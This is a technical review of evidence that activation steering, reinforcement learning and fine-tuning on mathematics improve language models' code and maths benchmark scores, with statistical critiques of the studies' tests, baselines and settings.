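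All six code comparisons are also positive. If each were an independent coin toss, six results in the same direction would have a p-value of 0.03. Across the three models and both benchmarks, steering gives 63 more solutions in 1,626 attempts, a gain of 3.9 points, and even an unpaired test on this total gives a p-value of about 0.02. But the three models attempted the same 542 tasks, two of them belong to the same family, and one method produced all six results, so a quirk of the method that suits a few MBPP+ tasks could raise all three models' scores. The gain on MBPP+ is still probably not due to chance. On HumanEval+, only Llama's result offers much evidence of a gain.

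### A coding study that reports its tests

Few papers on steering include calculations like these, but some work on code does. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. They then tested it on six other coding benchmarks and reported the number of tasks solved, a confidence interval and a p-value for every comparison. The study provides no evidence about transfer from mathematics, because both the training and the tests involved code.

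On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model solved 474 of 731 tasks and the base model 439. The 95% confidence interval for this gain runs from −0.2 to 9.7 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.059. Mehta and colleagues used an unpaired test, which treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples. They point out that this is conservative when both versions tend to solve the same tasks. A similar unpaired test gives p-values of at least 0.2 for all six of DynaSteer's code gains. A paired test could give lower values, but it needs the counts of problems solved only with steering and only without it, which are missing.

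Whether a gain is statistically significant can also depend on the choice of baseline. The trained model solved 49 of 113 tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark. The base model solved 35 according to the public leaderboard, which gives a p-value of 0.055, but only 30 when Mehta and colleagues ran it themselves, which gives 0.008. They used the higher public score for their headline result. They also pooled the benchmarks, counting two overlapping versions of one benchmark only once, and got an overall p-value of 0.0007.

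Small benchmarks need large gains. To detect a gain of δ four times out of five with a paired test, when a share d of the tasks change their result, the number of tasks required is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}.$$

If steering changes the outcome on one task in ten and the true gain is 2.4 points, detecting that gain would take about 1,300 tasks, eight times as many as HumanEval+ has.

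### Variation between runs and settings

Standard errors and paired tests account for chance in the choice of tasks. But a model that samples its tokens at random will also score differently when it is run again on the same tasks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured this by running nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, with different random seeds. On the small contest sets, the same model's scores could differ by more than 10 percentage points between runs.

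In Hochlehnert and colleagues' main results, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 71.5% on AMC23, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points over ten runs. The difference between two single runs of that model would have a standard deviation of 3.9 × √2, or 5.5 points, so a gain of 7.5 points like DynaSteer's would not be unusual even if steering had no effect. On MATH-500 the same model's standard deviation was only 0.3 points, though this estimate comes from just three runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. More runs give a better estimate of a model's accuracy on the 40 problems in AMC23, but they cannot show how it would do on a different set of 40.

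Settings also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, could shift a score by up to 15 points. Running the same test on a different computing cluster shifted AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

The limit on output length can have a larger effect than steering. Under a limit of 4,096 tokens, Zhuang and colleagues used steering to raise DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 60.8% to 78.4%. Hochlehnert and colleagues gave the unsteered model up to 32,768 tokens, and it scored 84.9%. DeepScaleR, which was trained further from that model, scored 81.2% with steering under the short limit and 87.8% without steering under the long one. The two groups also used different decoding and grading, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.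 But a user with enough computing time could apparently do better by letting the model finish. Steering is still useful when tokens are expensive, since the steered solutions were about a third shorter.

Some published gains have disappeared under these stricter conditions. The Open-RS developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15% on several mathematics benchmarks for models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in any of the three versions. Most other models trained this way did no better, with DeepScaleR the clear exception. Gains from training less polished base models held up well. One 7-billion-parameter model, for example, went from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500.

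### Relative improvement and points gained

Wang and colleagues summarise their results as an average improvement of 4.36% on mathematics and 3.60% on code. These are relative improvements over the second-best method in each column of their results, which is usually another steering method. On MBPP+, Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.50% with DynaSteer and 51.32% with the runner-up, so the improvement is

$$\frac{54.50 - 51.32}{51.32} = 6.2\%.$$

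DynaSteer is 3.2 percentage points ahead of the runner-up and 4.2 ahead of the unsteered model. Averaged over the six code comparisons, its lead is 2.1 points over the runner-up and 3.8 over the unsteered model. The published 3.60% is close to that 3.8, so a reader could easily mistake it for the gain over the unsteered model.

Relative figures also exaggerate gains that start from a low score. The largest improvement, 11.76% for Qwen3-1.7B on AMC23, is a lead of two problems over the runner-up. On HumanEval+, DynaSteer beat the runner-up by two to four tasks for each model, which is too few to rank the methods.

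Wang and colleagues also compare DynaSteer with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. They report a score of 84.6% for GRPO, a gain of 6.4%, and 82.3% for DynaSteer, a gain of 4.0%. Here the gains seem to be in percentage points, because subtracting them from the scores gives nearly the same starting score, about 78.2%. The paper doesn't name the model or benchmark used in this comparison, and DynaSteer's score doesn't match any in the main results, so we cannot tell how many problems separate the two methods.

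They suggest that GRPO leads because a set of fixed directions cannot capture everything that distinguishes good reasoning from bad. They still see a role for steering because GRPO needed about 160 gigabytes of GPU memory and up to 15 hours of training. DynaSteer needs only one 80-gigabyte GPU, though labelling its training examples also takes computing time.

### What happened when parts of the method changed

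An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Wang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-1.7B and also ran two other steering methods, TruthX and TruthFlow, on the same model. The table converts the scores to the number of problems solved.

| Version | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 346 | 107 | 190 |
| DynaSteer | 374 | 111 | 206 |
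| No uncertainty filter | 376 | 110 | 210 |
| No clustering | 364 | 109 | 201 |
| Mean difference instead of Fisher's vector | 363 | 108 | 200 |
| Singular value decomposition instead of Fisher's vector | 366 | 109 | 201 |
| Steering by token instead of by sentence | 359 | 106 | 185 |
| TruthX | 340 | 106 | 193 |
| TruthFlow | 345 | 105 | 197 |

The uncertainty filter restricts steering to sentences where the model's uncertainty seems high. Without it, the MBPP+ score rises from 54.50% to 55.56% and the MATH-500 score rises slightly, while HumanEval+ loses one task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter does not improve accuracy, and justify it by the tokens it saves. On MBPP+, steering added about 132 tokens per task without the filter and 13 with it. That saving is a good reason to keep the filter, but the accuracy results weaken the argument that steering has to happen at uncertain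 points to work.

Replacing Fisher's vector with the plain mean difference reduces the gain to 10 MBPP+ tasks instead of 16, and to 17 MATH-500 problems instead of 28. The two methods differ by only three tasks on HumanEval+ and six on MBPP+, so these comparisons need a paired test even more than the main ones do.

Two results make it harder to attribute the gains on code to better mathematical reasoning. Steering by token solved 13 more MATH-500 problems than the unsteered model, but fewer tasks on both code benchmarks. TruthX and TruthFlow solved more MBPP+ tasks without improving at mathematics. TruthFlow solved one fewer MATH-500 problem and scored lower on GSM8K and AMC23, but it solved seven more MBPP+ tasks, nearly half of DynaSteer's gain. Those seven tasks could be due to chance, or many kinds of change in the activations may affect MBPP+ scores.

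### Controls that would separate the causes

Steering with a random vector of the same length would test that last possibility, but Wang and colleagues report no such test. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), a study of steering on questions with several answer formats, describes a careful version of this control. It uses five random vectors, each scaled to the length of the steering vector and held fixed throughout the experiment. Subtracting their effect from the steering vector's effect leaves the part that depends on the steering vector's direction.

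*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) compares a vector that makes a model backtrack with several alternatives, including random noise. The vector had a much larger effect, but the noise also changed how often the model wrote "Wait". If random noise makes a model recheck its work, it could raise the model's score without carrying any information about which steps are right.

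A random direction is also an easy control to beat, because activations vary little along most directions. A harder control uses the directions along which activations vary most, which can be found without labels. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, included both controls when they studied edits meant to remove language-specific information from a model's activations. In two of their four models, the directions of greatest variation captured more of the difference between translations of the same problem than did one of the methods designed to find that difference.

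One of DynaSteer's ablations comes close to this harder control. It uses singular value decomposition, which finds the directions of greatest variation and which Wang and colleagues describe as unsupervised. This version still solved 20 of the 28 extra problems on MATH-500 and 11 of the 16 on MBPP+. If they applied the decomposition to differences between "truth" and "fallacy" states, the labels still influenced the result, so this is only a hint that much of the gain may not depend on finding the best direction.

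Punglia and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could produce the same gain. Their most effective edit raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on translated word problems from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the right language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. In a similar test, giving the worked examples in Chinese without editing the activations raised accuracy by 3.4 points, and the share of answers in the original language fell even further. The edit may have worked mainly by switching the model to a language it handles better.

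The other missing control is to run DynaSteer without a vector, regenerating the same sentences. DynaSteer rejects a sentence only if the model's confidence was low while generating it, so under random sampling the replacements will tend to be more confident even without steering, and confident sentences may lead to right answers more often. Under greedy decoding, this control would reproduce the original text, so any difference would have to come from the vector.

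### Settings chosen on the test problems

DynaSteer has several settings to choose, including the number of clusters, the steering strength and the number of attention heads to steer. Wang and colleagues plot how accuracy changes with each. Accuracy is 72.8% with one cluster, peaks at 74.8% with five and falls to 72.4% with eight. Increasing the strength from 0.3 to 3.0 raises accuracy from 69.8% to the same 74.8%. Steering 32 heads works best, and accuracy drops to 72.6% with 64 heads and 73.2% with 128.

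The peak of 74.8% equals Qwen3-1.7B's headline score on MATH-500, and the score with one cluster matches the ablation without clustering. The plots therefore almost certainly show results on the test problems, and Wang and colleagues describe no separate set for choosing the settings. If they chose the settings from these plots, the headline score is too high, because the best of several noisy scores is usually inflated by chance. For example, if four settings were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest would be about 1 point too high on average. With ten settings, it would be about 1.5 points too high.

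This problem affects the code scores less. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they used the same settings throughout, but if they did, the code benchmarks were a fairer test than the mathematics, because settings chosen on MATH-500 weren't tuned to HumanEval+ or MBPP+.

The usual remedy is to choose the settings on problems kept out of the final test. Zhuang and colleagues chose their steering strength this way. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, went further and split MATH-500 into three parts: 160 problems to build steering vectors, 60 to choose the layer, strength and other settings, and 280 for a single final test. They built the vectors from the difference between correct solutions by GPT-5.1 and the model's own solutions, right or wrong. They tested five or six steering methods on each of three models, but not DynaSteer.

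The best method for each model added only 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on the 280 problems. Qwen3-8B went from 228 solved to 236, Llama-3.1-8B from 136 to 145, and Gemma-2-9B from 141 to 143. These figures are slightly too high, because picking the best of several methods by test score introduces the same bias as picking the best setting. Llama solved 146 problems with a prompt, more than with any of the vectors. Cai and colleagues were less strict outside mathematics. For instruction following, they reported whichever configuration scored highest on the evaluation questions.

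Cai and colleagues then applied the same vectors and settings to two math contests, AMC23 and AIME 2024. No method improved Qwen3-8B's score of 24 out of 40 on AMC23, although all five had improved its score on MATH-500. One method raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 3 to 8 out of 30, but even if it gained five problems and lost none, the p-value would be 0.06. With Llama, the same method solved four more problems on AMC23 and one fewer on AIME 2024. They did not test any of the methods on programming problems like those in HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

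## Training on mathematics and testing on code

Training a model on mathematics can change its code score by 10 points or more, so luck in the choice of tasks matters less here than with steering. But similar experiments give opposite results. Fine-tuning one 14-billion-parameter model on a teacher's mathematical solutions lowered its LiveCodeBench score by 8 points in one study and raised it by 18 in another. The studies differ in how long they trained the model, who wrote the solutions and how well the model scored before fine-tuning, and each of these can change the result.

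### Two ways to learn from the same problems

Supervised fine-tuning needs problems with written solutions. A stronger model, known as the teacher, usually writes them, and a script throws out those with wrong final answers. Training on a teacher's output is called distillation. The model reads the problem and the teacher's solution up to some point, then gives a probability for every possible next token. Training lowers the loss

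$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where x is the problem, y<sub>t</sub> is the teacher's token at position t, T is the number of tokens and π is the probability that the model gives. If the model gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it adds only 0.69. Each update changes the weights slightly to make the teacher's tokens more probable, and one pass through all the solutions is an epoch. The model always continues the teacher's text during training, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

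Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The usual method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The "policy" is the model that writes the attempts.

Suppose the model attempts the problem of Tom's marbles eight times. Two attempts end in the right answer, 7, five end in 15 and one ends in 6. A script gives the two right attempts a reward of 1 and the others 0. GRPO then compares each reward r<sub>i</sub> with the rest of the group to get an advantage:

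$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The rarer outcome always has the advantage of larger magnitude, so if six of the eight attempts had been correct, the correct ones would have had 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73.

An update makes the tokens of attempts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. To stop one group of attempts from changing the model too much, GRPO limits the ratio ρ between a token's new and old probabilities. For each token it maximises

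$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big).$$

With typical clipping limits of 0.2 for decreases and 0.28 for increases, a token that started at a probability of 0.5 stops improving the training objective once it rises above 0.64 in a correct attempt or falls below 0.40 in a wrong one. All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so a faulty step in a solution with the right final answer becomes more probable along with the sound steps. The model then writes new attempts and the cycle repeats.

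Training on text that the model itself has just written is called on-policy. Imitating a teacher's solutions is off-policy.

### One base model, opposite results on code

Huan and colleagues applied both methods to Qwen3-14B-Base, using about 47,000 mathematics problems and no programming. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with 16 attempts per problem and 140 training steps. For fine-tuning, they trained on solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B for 1.5 epochs, or about 138 updates, so that the two runs would be similar in length.

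| Model | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 60.4% | 29.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 40.6% |
| After fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions | 85.0% | 21.9% |

The two trained models differ by 2.8 points on mathematics but by 18.7 points on code. The code test was the second version of LiveCodeBench, which has 511 problems, so even an unpaired comparison of two scores has a standard error of about 3 points. The choice of problems is therefore unlikely to explain either one model's rise of 10.9 points or the other's fall of 7.8. The standard error does not include variation between training runs, which could be large.

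Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning differed in two ways in this experiment. Reinforcement learning used a reward and the model's own solutions, while fine-tuning had the model imitate someone else's solutions. In the 2025 version of the paper, Huan and colleagues credited reinforcement learning. After further experiments, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning instead credits on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own solutions, whether through reinforcement learning or supervised learning.

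Supervised training can be on-policy if the model writes its own solutions, a script discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. On this account, whose solutions a model trains on matters more for protecting its code ability than which training algorithm the developer uses.

The contrast between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is less clear in the 2025 survey of public models than in the controlled experiment. On tasks such as reading comprehension and following instructions, all nine fine-tuned models had a negative Transferability Index, and four of the five models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. But on the group of reasoning benchmarks that includes code, eight of the nine fine-tuned models had a positive index, and two of the five reinforcement-learning models had a lower index than most of the fine-tuned ones.

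### What the Transferability Index hides

The index compares average relative improvements, so a benchmark where the base model scored very low can dominate it. The group of non-mathematical reasoning benchmarks contains LiveCodeBench, graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), healthcare exam questions (HeadQA) and a planning test (ACPBench).

For the fine-tuned model in the table above, the fall on code is a relative change of −26%, while the rise on ACPBench, from a starting score of 10.7%, is one of +541%. With four benchmarks in the group, code subtracts 7 points from the average and planning adds 135. A model could score zero on code, science and healthcare, and the average would still be

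$$\frac{541 - 100 - 100 - 100}{4} = 60,$$

which counts as positive transfer.

The 2025 version lists an index of 741.5 for one fine-tuned model whose code score fell, and nearly all of that index comes from the planning test. The other two trained models, including the reinforcement-learning model that gained 10.9 points on code, have indices of 68.6 and 79.6. Those two figures don't match the benchmark scores in the same table, which give about 86 and 84 when put into the formula.

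The base model's score of 10.7% is doubtful because ACPBench's questions here were multiple-choice, and guessing would normally score higher. Qwen3-14B-Base probably failed to give its answers in a format the script could parse, so any training that fixed this would have looked like a huge gain in planning.

### The same mathematics, tried on two model families

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) nearly repeated the experiment. They used the same base model and problem collection, ran GRPO for 200 steps, and fine-tuned on solutions by the same teacher for the same 1.5 epochs. Their untrained model scored 54.3% on ACPBench, and fine-tuning raised this by 7.5 points, compared with 57.9 points in the earlier experiment. The untrained model also scored higher on MATH-500, at 75.5% compared with 60.4% in the earlier experiment.

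If we calculate the index from their scores, we get about 2 for fine-tuning and 20 for reinforcement learning. One of the four mathematics benchmarks is different, but that does not explain so large a gap. The two methods rank as Huan and colleagues argue, and the ranking is clear once the planning test no longer outweighs everything else.

Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, on the same problems, and did a second training run of Qwen with 5,000 programming problems added. They tested all the models on three code benchmarks, including CodeContests, which consists of contest problems, and DELTA, which scores programs that simulate bouncing objects by the share of tests they pass.

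| Model and training | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 75.5 | 29.4 | 21.0 | 11.4 |
| – fine-tuning on mathematics | 87.7 | 18.8 | 11.9 | 3.0 |
| – GRPO on mathematics | 87.4 | 35.3 | 23.6 | 11.2 |
| – GRPO on mathematics and code | 88.3 | 36.7 | 30.2 | 11.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 80.9 | 30.5 | 24.4 | 9.6 |
| – fine-tuning on mathematics | 80.3 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
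| – GRPO on mathematics | 82.9 | 30.8 | 21.0 | 13.9 |

Fine-tuning lowered all six code scores. GRPO on mathematics raised four and lowered two, and the benchmarks that improved differed between the two models. Qwen improved on CodeContests and stayed level on DELTA, while Gemma got worse on CodeContests and better on DELTA. Outside code, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on most tasks. On ACPBench, Qwen gained 11.8 points and Gemma lost 4.3. On a test of using software tools, Qwen lost 8.2 points and Gemma gained 9.3.

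The Qwen and Gemma results are not fully comparable, because Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pre-trained, whereas Google had already trained the Gemma model to follow instructions and solve problems. GRPO raised Gemma's MATH-500 score by only 2.0 points, compared with 11.9 for Qwen, so there was much less improvement that could transfer to code. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that findings from Qwen, which account for much of the evidence in this field, apply to other models.

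The size of the effect also depends on the test settings. Cheng and colleagues reran CodeContests with 1,024 programs per problem, a slightly higher temperature and a shorter output limit. In this second test, GRPO on mathematics raised Qwen's average success rate by 6.1 points, compared with 2.6 in the first, and lowered Gemma's by 2.0 points, compared with 3.4.

Over those 1,024 attempts, the untrained Qwen model solved 238 of the 377 problems at least once, and the one trained on mathematics solved 240. Training had made correct programs more frequent but added little to the range of problems the model could solve. The model trained on both subjects had the highest single-attempt success rate, 31.6%, but over 1,024 attempts it solved only 228 problems, ten fewer than the untrained model.

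Adding programming problems to the training data raised the LiveCodeBench score by only 1.4 points over mathematics alone, but raised the AIME 2024 score from 33.1% to 46.2%. Training on code may help with hard mathematics more than training on mathematics helps with code, or two training runs of this kind may differ by that much anyway.

Some of the drop in scores after fine-tuning may come from a failure to produce readable answers. Both fine-tuned models scored zero on a benchmark of science questions and on HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up information. Yet the fine-tuned Qwen model had gained 13.7 points on GPQA-Diamond, so it is unlikely to have lost all its knowledge of science. The science benchmark cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, while GPQA-Diamond allowed 32,768, and a model trained on long traces may need more than 4,096 tokens to reach an answer. LiveCodeBench also allowed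 32,768 tokens, so the shorter limit doesn't explain the drop on code. Counting the responses that contained no runnable program would show whether the models wrote worse programs or just presented them badly.

### Fine-tuning for longer

Both studies stopped fine-tuning after 1.5 epochs, so their results don't cover longer training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model for eight epochs on 20,480 mathematics problems, using the same teacher's solutions, including its long reasoning traces. This took 640 updates, more than four times as many as Huan and colleagues used.

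After one epoch, the pattern was close to the earlier one, with a large improvement in mathematics and little on LiveCodeBench. As training continued, the code score dipped, recovered and then kept rising. By the end, MATH-500 had risen from 77.8% to 95.1% and LiveCodeBench from 37.5% to 55.1%. The 17.6-point gain on code is larger than any that GRPO produced in the two studies above.

The dip came at about the time when responses were longest. Early in training, the models often repeated the same reasoning. Later, their responses got shorter and they solved more problems. A short training run may therefore end when a model is at its worst, because it has learned to write at length like its teacher but not yet to use that length to solve problems.

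Repeating the same solutions also helped. Ren and colleagues compared three schedules of 640 updates each. One pass through all the problems gave 45.4% on LiveCodeBench, while eight passes through only 2,500 problems, with the same batch size, gave 51.7%. The main run, which made eight passes through the full set in larger batches, gave 55.1%. However, sixteen epochs with a high learning rate that was never lowered reduced performance broadly, including in mathematics.

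The choice of solutions had an even larger effect than the schedule. Ren and colleagues compared four sets of training data on three base models, and the table below gives the LiveCodeBench scores. The second set is the same as the first with the reasoning traces removed, leaving only the teacher's step-by-step summary and answer. The third uses the same problems with short human-written solutions, some of which skip steps. The fourth replaces the mathematics problems with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

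| Training data | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | InternLM2.5-20B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 29.1 | 17.6 |
| Teacher's traces and summaries | 55.1 | 31.0 | 26.0 |
| Teacher's summaries only | 40.3 | 31.8 | 17.9 |
| Short human solutions | 20.4 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Countdown, with traces | 43.8 | 32.8 | 22.1 |

Training on the short human solutions lowered every model's score on code by at least 13 points. It also lowered every model's MATH-500 score, so the drop on code does not show that better mathematics failed to transfer.

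Training on Countdown, which requires only basic arithmetic, raised all three code scores and helped every model more than training on summaries of real mathematics solutions did. The gains from Countdown therefore can't have come from knowledge of algebra or geometry. Ren and colleagues suggest that they came from the habit of searching, checking and backtracking in the long traces.

They also argue that stronger models benefit more, since a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained little or nothing on any benchmark from the same training. The code scores in the table only partly support this. Qwen3-8B gained 13.3 points on MATH-500 from the traces but only 1.9 on LiveCodeBench, where InternLM2.5 gained 8.4 from a much lower starting score.

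Even where transfer is strong, training on the tested subject works better. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on the same number of programming problems, it reached 66.9% on LiveCodeBench. Training on mathematics therefore produced about 60% of the improvement that training on code did. On AIME 2024, the model trained on mathematics scored higher than the one trained on code, 66.0% to 60.3%.

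Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO from the same base model, with the same problems and number of updates. Fine-tuning scored higher than GRPO on both mathematics benchmarks and on LiveCodeBench. They do not claim that fine-tuning is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that transfer depends on on-policy training, because the teacher's solutions were off-policy throughout. They are compatible with a weaker claim, that off-policy training is riskier and needs good solutions and enough time. The two methods also differ in what they could pass on. In GRPO, the improvement has to come from the model's own attempts. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, can also program well, and some of the general problem-solving habits in its mathematical traces may come from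 its training on other subjects.

### A large gain on HumanEval

The largest improvement on code in these studies comes from a smaller model and an older benchmark. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from the MATH training set, rewarding correct answers. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO. The model makes one attempt at a time, and a second network, the critic, predicts the reward. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction, which replaces the group average used in GRPO. If the critic predicts 0.25 and the attempt earns 1, the advantage is 0.75.

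Scores rose from 71.6% to 79.8% on MATH-500, from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval, and from 44.1% to 61.1% on MBPP. The 24.4-point gain on HumanEval is 40 more tasks solved out of 164, far too many to be due to chance. It is also about three times the gain on MATH-500, which is strange if better mathematics caused it.

In a second run, Yin and colleagues trained the same base model on 5,000 chat prompts instead of mathematics, with a reward model that scores responses by human preferences, without a reference answer. This model reached 79.2% on MATH-500 and 82.3% on HumanEval, where it solved one task fewer than the model trained on mathematics. Training on questions from many subjects gave 84.2% on HumanEval. Training on only 1,000 prompts produced most of the improvement.

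So the code gain did not depend on mathematics training. Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on open-ended prompts can improve reasoning across domains, and suggest that a good reward model may itself detect sound reasoning. That could be right, but a simpler possibility is that the base model could often already write the function but did not present it properly. Base models have not been trained to answer requests, and Yin and colleagues used a chat-style format for the code tests.

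Two fine-tuned models from the same study lend some support to the simpler explanation. Fine-tuning on 5,000 chat conversations lowered the MATH-500 score by 25.4 points but raised the HumanEval score by 6.1. Fine-tuning on mathematical solutions lowered the MATH-500 score by 5.8 points and raised the HumanEval score by 3.7.

Yin and colleagues checked for formatting problems in mathematics. Before training on mathematics, only 1.8% of the MATH-500 answers had sound reasoning in the wrong format, and after training 0.6% did. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. This is good evidence that reasoning improved on MATH-500, but it doesn't show whether better reasoning also explains the much larger gain on HumanEval. Counting errors the same way on HumanEval's 164 programs would settle that.

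### A teacher that corrects the student's own work

Distillation can be on-policy too. The student writes a solution, and the teacher gives its own probability for each token the student chose. The advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 1.10, and training makes the token more probable. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.61, and training makes it less probable. The student gets feedback on every token instead of a single reward at the end, and this feedback doesn't require knowing the right answer.

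In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained student models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters this way on mathematics problems, and both improved clearly on LiveCodeBench. The size of the improvement depended on the teacher. When teacher and student came from the same base model, training on mathematics problems worked about as well as training on programming problems, and either brought the student close to the teacher's level on code. When they came from different base models, programming problems worked consistently and substantially better.

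The student seems to learn the teacher's general way of working rather than anything specific to the problems. Within mathematics, Li and colleagues found that problems the teacher failed in all four attempts were as useful for training as those it solved every time. Training on GSM8K's grade-school problems still produced more than 80% of the improvement.

This also means that a student can get worse. One teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, was weaker than its student on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, and training lowered the student's score. A gain on code after this kind of distillation therefore depends on the teacher being better at code, and does not show that working through mathematics problems would have improved the student's programming without such a teacher.

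The 7-billion-parameter student's results hint indirectly at real transfer from mathematics to code. Its best teacher, Polaris-7B, was trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics. If that training is why Polaris-7B was ahead on LiveCodeBench, then training on mathematics had already improved a model's code before the distillation began.

### The changes side by side

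The table gives changes in percentage points from the untrained model. Every row uses MATH-500 for mathematics, and all but the last use LiveCodeBench for code. The table leaves out on-policy distillation, for which Li and colleagues plot the code results as curves.

| Study | Method | Base model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | GRPO | Qwen3-14B-Base | +27.4 | +10.9 |
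| Huan and colleagues | Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions, 1.5 epochs | Qwen3-14B-Base | +24.6 | −7.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues | GRPO | Qwen3-14B-Base | +11.9 | +5.9 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions, 1.5 epochs | Qwen3-14B-Base | +12.2 | −10.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues | GRPO | Gemma-3-12B-IT | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions, 1.5 epochs | Gemma-3-12B-IT | −0.6 | −21.6 |
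| Ren and colleagues | Fine-tuning on a teacher's long traces, 8 epochs | Qwen3-14B-Base | +17.3 | +17.6 |
| Ren and colleagues | Fine-tuning on a teacher's long traces, 8 epochs | Qwen3-8B-Base | +13.3 | +1.9 |
| Ren and colleagues | Fine-tuning on a teacher's long traces, 8 epochs | InternLM2.5-20B-Base | +26.6 | +8.4 |
| Ren and colleagues | Fine-tuning on short human solutions, 8 epochs | Qwen3-14B-Base | −3.0 | −17.1 |
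| Yin and colleagues | PPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | +8.2 | +24.4 (HumanEval) |

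## Training without correct answers, and test problems seen before

When reinforcement learning on MATH raises a model's scores, rewarding correct answers may have taught the model to reason better. Researchers can test this by repeating the training with a reward that ignores the correct answers. If most of the gain remains, something else must explain it, such as tidier output or better recall of problems from pre-training.

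### Rewarding confidence instead of correctness

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method that rewards a model for being confident. At each position t in a response, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary V. Intuitor measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which all tokens are equally likely, and averages over the T positions:

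$$u = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\big(|V|\,p_{t,j}\big).$$

This quantity, self-certainty, is zero when the model assigns every token the same probability, and it rises as probability concentrates on a few tokens. With a four-token vocabulary, for example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

The rest of the training is ordinary GRPO. The model attempts each problem seven times, and self-certainty replaces the 0 or 1 that a script would assign. On the problem of Tom's marbles, an attempt that reached 15 with high self-certainty would therefore earn more reward than a less certain one that reached 7. The method can only work if correct attempts tend to be the more confident ones.

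Zhao and colleagues trained several models on the 7,500 MATH training problems, basing the reward on either reference answers (GRPO) or the model's self-certainty (Intuitor). The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | MATH-500: before | GRPO | Intuitor | LiveCodeBench: before | GRPO | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
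| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | – | 83.4 | 35.8 | – | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
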